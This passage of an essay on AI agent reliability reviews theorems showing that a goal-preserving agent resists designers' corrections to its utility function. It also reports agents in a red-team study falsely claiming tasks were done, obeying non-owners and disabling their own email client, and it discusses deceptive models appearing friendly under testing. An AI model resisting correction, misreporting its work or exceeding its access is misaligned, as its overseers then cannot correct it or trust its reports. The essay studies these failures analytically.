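For example, a general-purpose agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will then rate every position as perfect. A realistic agent doesn't, because a successor that values every position equally will lose games, which is bad according to its present utility function. The courier that let a garage replace its program was an ignorant agent, because it assumed it would still choose the roads afterwards.

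A realistic agent values an action a combined with a successor policy π′ at

E[u + γ × (the value, judged by u, of what π′ will do)],

where u is the present utility function and γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose as well as the first would have, in all the situations the agent actually reaches.

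The proof is by induction. Suppose an agent with an optimal policy is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after some observation. The original policy would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every observation positive probability, the successor has a lower expected value, and an agent following an optimal policy won't choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to the choice of its successor.

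"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers got the goal wrong and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will want to stop the learning and keep its current function. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. Leike and Hutter's agent with a bad prior needed such a rule to escape its false beliefs. If a similar agent could modify itself, it might delete the rule because those false beliefs would justify doing so.

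### Four small imperfections

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but gives the agent one of four imperfections, each limited in size.

1. Its choice can be worth up to ε less than the best one.
2. Its utility function can be wrong by up to ε at each step.
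3. The probability it gives to any set of possible next observations can be wrong by up to ε.
4. Its discount factor is too low, so it is too impatient.

Each step is worth between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can expect is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 10. Tětek and colleagues calculate how much of the attainable value the agent could lose from step t onwards, as someone living at step t would count it. The largest possible losses for the first three imperfections are

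errors of choice: ε/γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ)

inaccurate utility function: 2ε/(1 − γ)

inaccurate beliefs: 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table sets ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9.

| Step | Errors of choice | Inaccurate utility function | Inaccurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 and later | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

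Errors of choice are the least harmful of the three at first, but discounting lets them grow until the agent loses everything. A loss of δ at step t lowers the agent's expected value at step 1 by only γ^(t−1) × δ, so a choice that seems only slightly wrong now can lead to a huge loss later. Suppose each policy hands over to a slightly different one, and the first 66 act perfectly while all the later ones achieve nothing. From step 67 onwards, the agent loses the full value of 10. Discounted to step 1, that loss is 0.9^66 × 10, or just under 0.01, so the first policy in this succession counts as an almost perfect choice.

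Errors of belief don't grow in this way if the agent chooses perfectly. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that it will hand over only to successors that are optimal by the same beliefs and utility function, so later versions are no more mistaken than the first. If the agent misjudges the value of every plan by at most d, it can lose up to 2d, because it can overrate the plan it picks by d and underrate the best plan by d. A utility function that is wrong by 0.01 at each step gives d = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and a loss of up to 0.2. Inaccurate beliefs cause larger losses because a forecast can drift further from the truth the further ahead it extends. A forecast of the next ten steps as a whole can be wrong by about 0.1.

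A loss that doesn't grow can still be large, for example when an agent discounts future rewards too heavily. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first plan is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. If the correct factor is 0.99, the plans are worth 6.8 and 93.2, and the agent loses 86 of a possible 100 even without modifying itself.

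Choosing more accurately only postpones the worst case. If ε falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the possible loss reaches its ceiling at step 89 instead of step 67. Looking further ahead delays it longer. With ε still at 0.01 but a discount factor of 0.99, the ceiling rises to 100 and the loss doesn't reach it until step 918.

### What the result assumes

These bounds describe the worst case. An agent whose errors were random might never choose a line of successors that act perfectly and then all fail together, and nobody has worked out what a typical agent would do. The model also lets the agent change itself in any way at any step. Real systems can't do this, but Tětek and colleagues suspect that limited changes could have nearly the same effect over a long time.

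The loss matters only to people who care about step 67 for its own sake. Someone who discounted later rewards at the agent's rate would lose at most 0.01 in total. But designers often add discounting because the distant future is too hard to compute, not because they don't care about it.

The theorem guarantees the agent's judgement only at the first step. An agent with a fixed program that chose well for 66 steps and then stopped doing so would do just as badly. Self-modification makes the guarantee easier to lose, because the agent may later use a different judgement from the one that passed the test at the start.

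For the same reason, outside correction could help a lot, but the model does not include it. If an engineer restored the original program every 20 steps, and that program judged later situations as well as it judged the first, each restoration would bring its choices back to within 0.01 of the best. The agent might also correct itself by reasoning that it makes small mistakes and should therefore leave its program alone. Tětek and colleagues point out that this reasoning is subject to the same errors as the agent's other choices. They leave open whether an agent that knew its own error rate precisely would modify itself less.

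The belief bound assumes that the error in the agent's beliefs stays below ε. An agent that rewrites the way it learns may break this assumption. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict between changes that raise an agent's utility and its ability to learn. Learning can be guaranteed for every data-generating process only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible the agent's models can become. Suppose the courier has records of 20 afternoons, each either clear or jammed, so that there are 2^20 possible patterns, or about a million. If it rewrites itself so that it can fit any of them, it will always find one that matches its records perfectly, but the match won't help it predict the next afternoon. A wider set of hypotheses helped the courier discover the Friday jams, but it can also leave the courier unable to learn from the data it has.

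### Changes in working systems

Experiments with language models test parts of this, though none tests the theorems. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents written statements of values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of them edit the statements after each round of work. Each version had ten runs. The gap between the highest and lowest of six average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when agents could edit them. With fixed values, agents given openness scored significantly better than agents with no stated values, but this advantage was no longer significant when agents could edit their values. In a preliminary reading, the researchers found that the edited statements had grown longer and more specific to the task.

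The agents may have been treating their "values" as working advice rather than goals. If so, goal preservation gave them no reason to leave the statements unchanged. The experiment gives little evidence that agents will improve themselves by revising such advice. At least one group seems to have edited out something useful, although with ten runs the loss could be due to chance.

An agent's goal can also shift without the agent deciding to change it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models that were told to maximise profit in a 30-step simulation and then pressured to do otherwise. All except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had other models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, where they could see its record of drifting. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, now drifted too, and generally further.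 Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held firmly to the goal throughout.

This resembles the error that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats past actions in its record as evidence of what an expert would do. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because in their model a policy can change only when the agent chooses a successor. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, and those that reasoned before acting resisted drift better.

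### When a reliable critic is wrong

To repair itself, an agent first has to find its mistakes. It may have a good critic, either built in or external, to help. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that following the critic's recommendations can make the agent worse, even though it seems obvious that the agent should follow them.

In the main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The evaluator identifies no particular error and is mistaken in this case, but the agent can't know that. The part of the agent that assesses its own work accepts the warning, while the agent goes on believing its conclusion. Philosophers use the term epistemic akrasia for believing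 something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

Two principles bear on this case.

1. The Non-Akrasia Requirement is that a rational agent never holds both beliefs at once.
2. Self-Assessment Authority is that an agent should give up any conclusion that its self-assessment judges unjustified.

The second principle demands more than the first, which an agent could satisfy by keeping the conclusion and dropping the criticism. Philosophers disagree about which, if either, the agent should give up. On one view, the warning defeats the justification the code provided, so the agent must give up its conclusion. Michael Titelbaum holds that the agent should instead drop the misleading criticism. Others, such as Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think the agent may keep both, because the code can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the criticism.

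If an agent believes both that the function is unsafe and that its evidence doesn't support this, it could wrongly infer that the evidence is misleading. By the same reasoning, it could dismiss any warning about its reliability by citing the conclusions that the warning calls into question.

### The case for deferring, and its limits

Designers might set this dispute aside and ask which policy works better. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 warnings that its conclusions rest on faulty reasoning, and 900 of them are right. Keeping a conclusion scores 1 if the reasoning is sound and −1 if it is faulty, while giving one up scores 0. An agent that always defers scores 0, and one that keeps every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800. If the agent can't tell which warnings are misleading, it should defer.

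Agolli replies that some artificial agents may be able to tell sound cases from faulty ones, even if their self-assessment doesn't distinguish them. The process that determines whether an agent keeps a conclusion might respond to an internal signal that is unavailable to its self-assessment. Suppose this signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and in 45 of the 900 faulty ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present scores 95 − 45 = 50.

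The self-assessment may also be based on its own evidence, such as a quick check that is sometimes wrong. In the example, the 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present, check favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Signal present, check not favourable | 57 | 44 |
| No signal, check favourable | 2 | 19 |
| No signal, check not favourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. It is highly accurate, judging 40 + 880 = 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. But a rule that forces the agent to follow it changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent and the self-assessment disagree, shown in the second row. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those cases, so following it lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

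The critic is still useful in those cases, because its criticism is a good reason to recheck a conclusion, though not to abandon it. Suppose the agent scores its published reports in the same way, and can lose 0.2 points to find out for certain whether a conclusion is sound before publishing it. If it publishes all 140 conclusions it keeps, it scores 50. If it publishes only the 39 that the critic approves, it scores 37. If it also checks the 101 disputed conclusions and publishes the sound ones, it scores 37 + 57 − 20.2 = 73.8.

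This advantage depends on the stakes. If keeping a faulty conclusion did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a sound one does good, the agent would do better to drop all 101 disputed conclusions than to keep them. In the library example, a missed vulnerability may be much worse than a false alarm, which favours keeping the conclusion. With other stakes, the critic would be right if the numbers were slightly different.

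### Why agreement is a poor target

Training an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree might not avoid the problem. Agolli compares the library case with one in which an auditing agent concludes that someone has paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly counts against the conclusion, but the agent keeps the conclusion when, in this case, it should give it up.

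Both agents hold a conclusion that their self-assessment rejects, so the conflict alone does not distinguish them. Training for agreement might teach the auditor to drop bad conclusions, or it might teach its critic to approve whatever the auditor believes, and either result would earn a perfect agreement score. An agent may disagree with itself more often for a while as its self-assessment improves, because it notices errors it used to miss.

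Under Agolli's proposed principle of Comparative Authority, self-criticism justifies a closer look at a conclusion, but designers need evidence before they let it force a withdrawal. The evidence must show that forced withdrawals improve the agent's record among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

Nobody has shown that a real system works like the agent in the example. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that Agolli cites. Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states, and on one set of questions it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Models can therefore contain information about their errors that doesn't appear in their output. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and the example requires a signal that tracks the reasoning,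 which no study has measured.

The conflict also lasts only while the agent assesses itself without considering its record. If it were told afterwards which of its disputed conclusions were sound, and kept a tally, it would find that 57 of the 101 were, and it would start to approve them when assessing itself. It would then keep the same conclusions without contradicting itself. This requires data about its past decisions, and a cleverer critic without that data could go on making the same mistake.

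### Building self-monitoring separately

If ordinary training doesn't produce good self-assessment, developers may have to build it on purpose, as Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They distinguish strategies for solving a problem from metacognitive strategies, which manage the problem-solving ones. A cardiologist may know the rules "trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more". Metacognition leads her to notice that a junior colleague knows this patient's history better, and to follow the second rule. The three functions of metacognition are to seek missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and catch results that make no sense.

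Johnson and colleagues doubt that experience alone will teach a model metacognition. Training usually rewards a model for its output, not the reasoning behind it, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning when to doubt itself. They also suspect that humans evolved most of their metacognition but learn particular strategies during their lives. They offer this as a starting point and acknowledge that culture and upbringing also shape metacognition.

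They suggest training a model first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for and then to carry it out, or rewarding it only when both its strategy and its answer are right. If training isn't enough, designers could change the system itself, for example by adding a separate module that checks its reasoning, or by making it stop and reconsider when its confidence is too low.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support the first half of this argument, because their models judged their own limits much better after training for that skill. But those models needed only a different reward, not a new architecture. The judgement they learned was also much simpler than the cardiologist's, since a program could check the answer to each question. When values conflict or nobody knows what might happen, there may be no such answer. Johnson and colleagues propose comparing the model's choices with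 those of a wise person, or having people rate its explanations, though a model could get good ratings by sounding humble.

Some of the proposed designs also conflict with Agolli's argument. One would have several AI systems work on critical tasks and require them to agree before giving an answer. If the dissenting system is usually the one that has noticed something the others missed, this rule could suppress the best answers. A system that stops whenever its confidence is low also needs that confidence to match how likely it is to be right, and the models tested so far were overconfident about their own work.

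A further objection is that better self-monitoring makes an agent more effective at pursuing any goal, including a badly chosen one. An agent with a bad goal would waste less effort and make fewer of the mistakes that might have alerted its designers. Johnson and colleagues hope that wisdom would also improve an agent's aims, because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But that correlation comes from people, who live among others and depend on their goodwill. Johnson and colleagues concede that machine wisdom might differ in form from human wisdom and might harm humans.

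They give three replies. First, trying to make AI systems wiser would add risk compared with halting AI progress, but the actual alternative is to make them more capable without making them wiser. Second, for some time people will use AI as a tool alongside their own judgement. Third, the benefits should reinforce one another, since a system that can explain itself, for example, is easier for people to correct. The second reply is less convincing now that copies of a model can work for weeks on problems the model chose itself. The first is stronger, but it compares present practice with an attempt that succeeds. If the attempt only half succeeded, people might trust the system's expressions of doubt and check its work less, even though its judgement of its own limits had hardly improved.

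## How the failures of AI agents change with capability

A critic or a second attempt is more likely to fix a mistake that the agent wouldn't repeat. A courier that occasionally misreads a house number will probably get it right on the next try, but one that thinks a street is in the wrong town will drive to the wrong town every time. The false beliefs in earlier sections, about Fridays, warehouse crews and untried roads, all produce mistakes that repeat. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of language models' error repeats in this way, and whether the proportion changes as models reason for longer and grow larger.

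### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a program attempts the same delivery many times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and succeeds with probability p. Its error is the average squared distance between its score and the perfect score of 1. This splits into two parts:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p).

The bias is the distance between the program's average score and the perfect score. The variance measures how much single attempts scatter around the average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error across them. It is 0 if the program makes some errors but does the same thing every time it attempts a given task.

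The table compares two programs on ten deliveries.

| | Always fails | Succeeds half the time | Always succeeds | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |
| New program | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

The new program makes a sixth as many errors, with lower bias and lower variance. But its error-incoherence has tripled, because its bias fell more than its variance.

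For pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that the program would succeed if it retried one of its failed deliveries, chosen at random. On a single task, this equals the success rate. If a program's success rate on one delivery improves from 20 to 90 per cent, its error-incoherence also rises from 20 to 90 per cent, simply because it fails less often.

Hägele and colleagues used this formula for software repairs, where each unit test either passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, they had the leading models give each option a probability, and measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is logarithmic. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.3 on every attempt. Its error is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, all of it bias. If the model instead gives the right option 0.9 on half its attempts and 0.1 on the other half,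 its average error is also 1.20, but 0.51 of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is 42 per cent.

### Longer reasoning

The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, which anyone can download. Much stronger models have appeared since. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each. On one question about being disconnected, which they picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

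In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. It was also higher on repairs in which the models took more actions. But models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

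*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves may explain why errors are more incoherent in longer attempts. A short argument may make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a long one could make a case for several. Suppose a question has four options, and a model answers correctly in 40 per cent of both its short and its long attempts. If all its short errors go to option B, and its long errors are spread equally over B, C and D, its error-incoherence, measured by squared error, is 40 per cent for the short attempts and 60 per cent for the long ones. Any model might show this difference.

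Another experiment also suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself make errors less consistent. Companies let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how long a model thinks. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. So making a model think for longer doesn't generally make its errors less consistent, even though errors are less consistent on the attempts where it happens to think for longer. Perhaps models think for longer on attempts that are already going badly. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets may help by letting a model backtrack and correct its errors. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a sign of such corrections, but found no clear relationship with error-incoherence across the two sets of questions. The correlation between long attempts and inconsistent errors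 could still help an engineer judge which failures a second attempt might fix.

Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each contribute 0.05 to a model's error, averaging ten answers reduces the variance's contribution to 0.005 and leaves the bias's unchanged. The error falls from 0.1 to 0.055, and the error-incoherence falls from 50 to 9 per cent.

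This remedy has two limits. An agent that acts in the world often can't go back and try again, and some choices, such as which of two roads a courier takes, can't be averaged. Averaging also doesn't correct a false belief that all the copies share. If 32 copies of the courier all think that the motorway is no riskier on Fridays, they will all send the van into the same traffic jam.

### Larger models

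To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

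The two-program example suggests why difficulty might matter. A model that used to fail a hard question every time and now sometimes gets it right has improved but become less consistent. A large model already answers easy questions correctly almost every time, and many of its remaining errors on them may come from a few things it has learned wrongly.

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of size by using a task with an exactly known goal. They trained small models, with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by moving downhill. Each model then took 2,048 steps, starting each one where the last had ended. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective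 faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

This experiment measures something slightly different from the others. The models always took the same step from the same place, so the variance comes from different starting points, not repeated attempts. The small models also had low variance partly because they got stuck, which does not indicate a firm objective.

### The "hot mess" hypothesis

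Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. If AI systems follow this pattern, very capable ones would be more likely to cause accidents than to skillfully pursue a wrong goal. In a blog post about their results, Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

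The original evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

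Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and the question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. These two don't always go together. A thermostat seems to have one goal because it can do only one thing, while a large company has many projects, which may look like a muddle from outside even if it manages them well. Failures can also look different in a more capable agent. We call a person careless for leaving a window open with the heating on, because the person could have closed it, but we wouldn't call a thermostat careless for heating the same room.

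### Objections and replies

The sharpest criticism came from RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post that drew replies from two people writing as authors of the paper. RobertM first objected to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias a thousand times smaller would have an error-incoherence of 99.9 per cent, though it would rarely make a mistake. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

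One author accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The revised version uses "error-incoherence". The other author agreed with the point about the broken model but defended the measure. This author thought a model whose few errors are nearly all variance is much safer than one with the same number of consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one occasion to the next. That is a good reason to worry less about harms that need sustained effort, but it is less reassuring about harms that a single command can cause.

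A commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of matching pennies chooses at random and wins half the rounds. If the target is to win every round, the player's error is 0.5, and half of that is variance, although the player has done nothing wrong. The objection has little effect on the published results, because the tasks had definite right answers, but it limits how far the measure can apply to negotiation and other contests in which being unpredictable is an advantage.

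RobertM's second objection was that most of the experiments on size showed error-incoherence staying level or falling. The author who defended the paper replied that it clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. Those two were the survey and the experiment with the valley, while in the third, which used real language models, the result depended on the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post after the criticism. They now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent", and call the link between error-incoherence and longer tasks their most robust finding.

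The third dispute is about what these results imply for much more capable systems. RobertM thought they implied almost nothing. The author replied that error trends have often continued from very small models to very large ones, and that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments. Total error has often followed such trends, but nobody has yet shown that the split between bias and variance changes as regularly, and the exception of Llama 3 gives some reason to doubt it.

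Another commenter argued that the split might matter. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game had learned to run to the right instead. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent skilfully ran past it. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in this consistent way, since it has no reason to choose at random. If highly capable models mostly failed inconsistently, that would be some evidence that they don't have well-organised wrong goals. The commenter called the evidence so far "extremely weak".

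It would be weaker still if a model could hide its goals. The author said that a deceptive model fits the framework easily because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want, which is bias. But the measure can describe only the errors that appear in a test, and RobertM replied that such a model would look friendly during the tests. Its only visible errors would be honest mistakes, which could be as inconsistent as anyone else's.

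### Different causes behind one number

Inconsistent failures can also have different causes and so need different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates these failures as follows.

1. The agent had the relevant information but lost track of it. For example, a courier reads at the start of the day that one customer's dog bites, and forgets this by the fortieth stop.
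2. The agent never had the information, though it could have got it by asking a question or opening a file.
3. The agent had the information and took it into account, but gave it the wrong weight.

The post also suggests how to tell these causes of failure apart. A tester could repeat the failed task and insert the information the agent may have forgotten just before the decision. If the agent now acts correctly, it had lost track of that information. If it still fails, the tester could give it an explicit way to ask for more information before it acts. Any failures that remain would be errors of judgement or values. The post predicts that loss of information will account for most inconsistent errors on long tasks, but reports no experiment.

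The distinction would help show what more capability might do. A better memory should reduce failures of the first type, while an agent that doesn't know what it is missing may need a better self-model before it thinks to ask. An agent that gives something the wrong weight may well do so every time, so its errors would appear as bias. Mistakes can be perfectly consistent, as the courier's Friday jams are. A commenter on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* overlooked this in saying that the link between harder tasks and inconsistent errors was too obvious to need testing, on the grounds that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

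### Consistent preferences and inconsistent work

Coherence can also mean that an agent's preferences fit together, unlike those of Omohundro's traveller, who drove in circles between three cities. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this kind of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models have more internally consistent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found substantial incoherence even in capable models, but less of it when the models reasoned.

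These findings don't contradict the hot mess hypothesis, because they concern something different. Preference studies test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, while error-incoherence is the share of its remaining errors that vary between attempts. An agent can have consistent preferences and still fail in a different way each time it tries to satisfy them.

Suppose the courier always ranks the early plane above the later one, and the later one above no plane at all. A delivery takes 100 steps, and any slip makes it fail. If the courier slips once in 100 steps on average, it completes 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of its deliveries. After more training, it slips once in 1,000 steps and completes about 90 per cent. On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it has risen from 37 to 90 per cent, even though the courier's preferences stayed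 consistent and it now fails about a sixth as often.

The length of the task may also matter. A model needs to do little work to say which of two outcomes it prefers, and larger models also made more consistent errors on the easy questions in MMLU. A long task gives a model more opportunities to lose track of its aim. Jhaveri and colleagues note that current models don't keep a stable persona over long conversations and sessions, and some of the models in *Inherited Goal Drift* abandoned a goal when they took over from a model that had drifted. A model could therefore state consistent preferences when asked but act on them unevenly over a day's work.

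The results on reasoning also agree more than they first appear to. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning slightly reduces incoherence in preferences, and in most models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence. But unusually long reasoning on a particular attempt may only be a sign that the model is struggling.

Whether consistency is an improvement depends on what the agent is consistent about. Omohundro's traveller saves fuel by ranking the three cities consistently. But an agent that consistently overrates itself will keep making the same mistake, so a second attempt won't reveal it. Chen and colleagues found a similarly mixed result in 2025 when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases. GPT-4 was more accurate on problems with an objective solution, but showed stronger human-like biases where the answer was a matter of preference.

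### Calculating the right answer and not using it

A model can also work out the best action and then choose another. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), Liu, Chen and Zhong gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a standard problem about how much stock to order. All three models are now old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but some people take it to show that more intelligent models decide less rationally.

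In the newsvendor problem, a vendor has to order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose a paper costs 75 cents and sells for $1, unsold papers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The vendor should add papers as long as the chance of selling the next one is above 75 per cent, so the right order is 25 papers, with an expected profit of about $3.13. If a paper costs only 25 cents, the right order is 75 papers and the expected profit is about $28.13.

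People tend to order too close to the average demand of 50, so they order too few papers when the margin is high and too many when it is low. In the example, ordering 50 costs the vendor about $3 in either case, which is a ninth of the profit at the high margin and all of it at the low one. Many people also order more after a busy day, though yesterday's sales don't help predict today's when the distribution of demand is known and each day is independent.

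The models had 15 rounds in each scenario and learned the demand and their profit after every round. All three ordered too little at high margins and too much at low ones. GPT-4 did worst, with deviations up to 70 per cent larger than people's, while GPT-4o came close to the best possible orders. According to *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, a CUHK Business School article based on an interview with Chen, GPT-4 would calculate the right quantity and then change it to manage risk, even in a scenario where every possible order made a profit. The article adds that the Llama model couldn't apply the rules reliably and that GPT-4o kept to simple formulas.

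GPT-4 found the better order but then made the wrong final choice, like Skyrms's compulsive loser. Giving the models the formula for the best order helped a good deal but didn't remove the bias, which makes sense if ignorance of the formula wasn't the main problem.

Liu and colleagues call the result a "paradox of intelligence" because they regard GPT-4 as the more sophisticated model and GPT-4o as one built for efficiency. But GPT-4o was the newer model, so one could equally describe the result as progress. Because the three models differ in size, age, maker and training, the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. It also doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the biases come from the models' architecture, because they didn't vary the architecture while holding the training fixed.

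Chen says in the CUHK article that he and his colleagues have since tested newer models and still find biases. Some of these models overthink as GPT-4 did, though in different ways, and others make new kinds of error. The article names no models and gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether the errors have become larger or smaller. It does suggest an easy safeguard for problems like this one: an ordinary program could compare the model's final order with the quantity the model calculated, though this works only if someone can write down the right formula in advance.

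### Agents that misjudge their own situation

Tests like these give the model all the information it needs about its situation. A working agent has to find out for itself what its tools can do, who is giving it orders and whether its last action worked. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make such agents fail in a live laboratory. Of the six agents named in the paper, four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and a human owner, and could use email and a chat service, run commands and rewrite its own instructions.

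The study describes eleven cases in which agents failed. They obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information and took part in loops that used up resources. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that they hadn't. For example, they said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client. It lost its own ability to use email and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

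These are errors about the agent's own situation, and more careful reasoning from the same beliefs wouldn't have corrected them. An agent that believes it has deleted a file has no reason to delete it again. It needs to check whether the file is gone, which usually takes one more command. Good's theorem supports making such an easy check, but an agent that is certain its command worked expects to learn nothing from checking, so it may not do it.

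We can't be sure that the agents believed their reports. Shapira and colleagues stress that when they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only what it did and said. Language models learn from text in which people who announce that they have deleted a file have usually deleted it. A model could therefore announce a deletion because such announcements normally follow such requests, even if it has no record that the deletion succeeded. The result is the same for the owner, but the remedies differ. An agent with a false belief needs to check its work, while an agent that reports success out of habit needs training that penalises reports its records don't support.

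Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to a gap in the agents' self-models. They use Mirsky's scale of autonomy, on which a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself, and a level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. They place their agents at level 2. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files, but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

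Yet these agents often asked for help. They rarely used the features that would have let them work unattended, and they usually requested detailed instructions even when people had told them to act on their own. Their requests seem to have had little to do with whether they needed help. Simply making an agent more cautious might therefore lead it to interrupt its owner more often about routine work, and it might still disable its email without asking. As with the overconfident forecasts of success, lowering an agent's confidence on every task doesn't teach it which tasks are beyond it.

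The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The agents resisted some attacks, such as a request to help forge the sender of an email. Some of their problems came from the software around the models, which often failed to run scheduled tasks. The study wasn't designed to compare stronger models with weaker ones, so it doesn't show whether these errors decline with capability. It does show that they can occur in models the researchers chose for their strength at programming and similar work. One agent set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers, finding the right tools and correcting its wrong assumptions.
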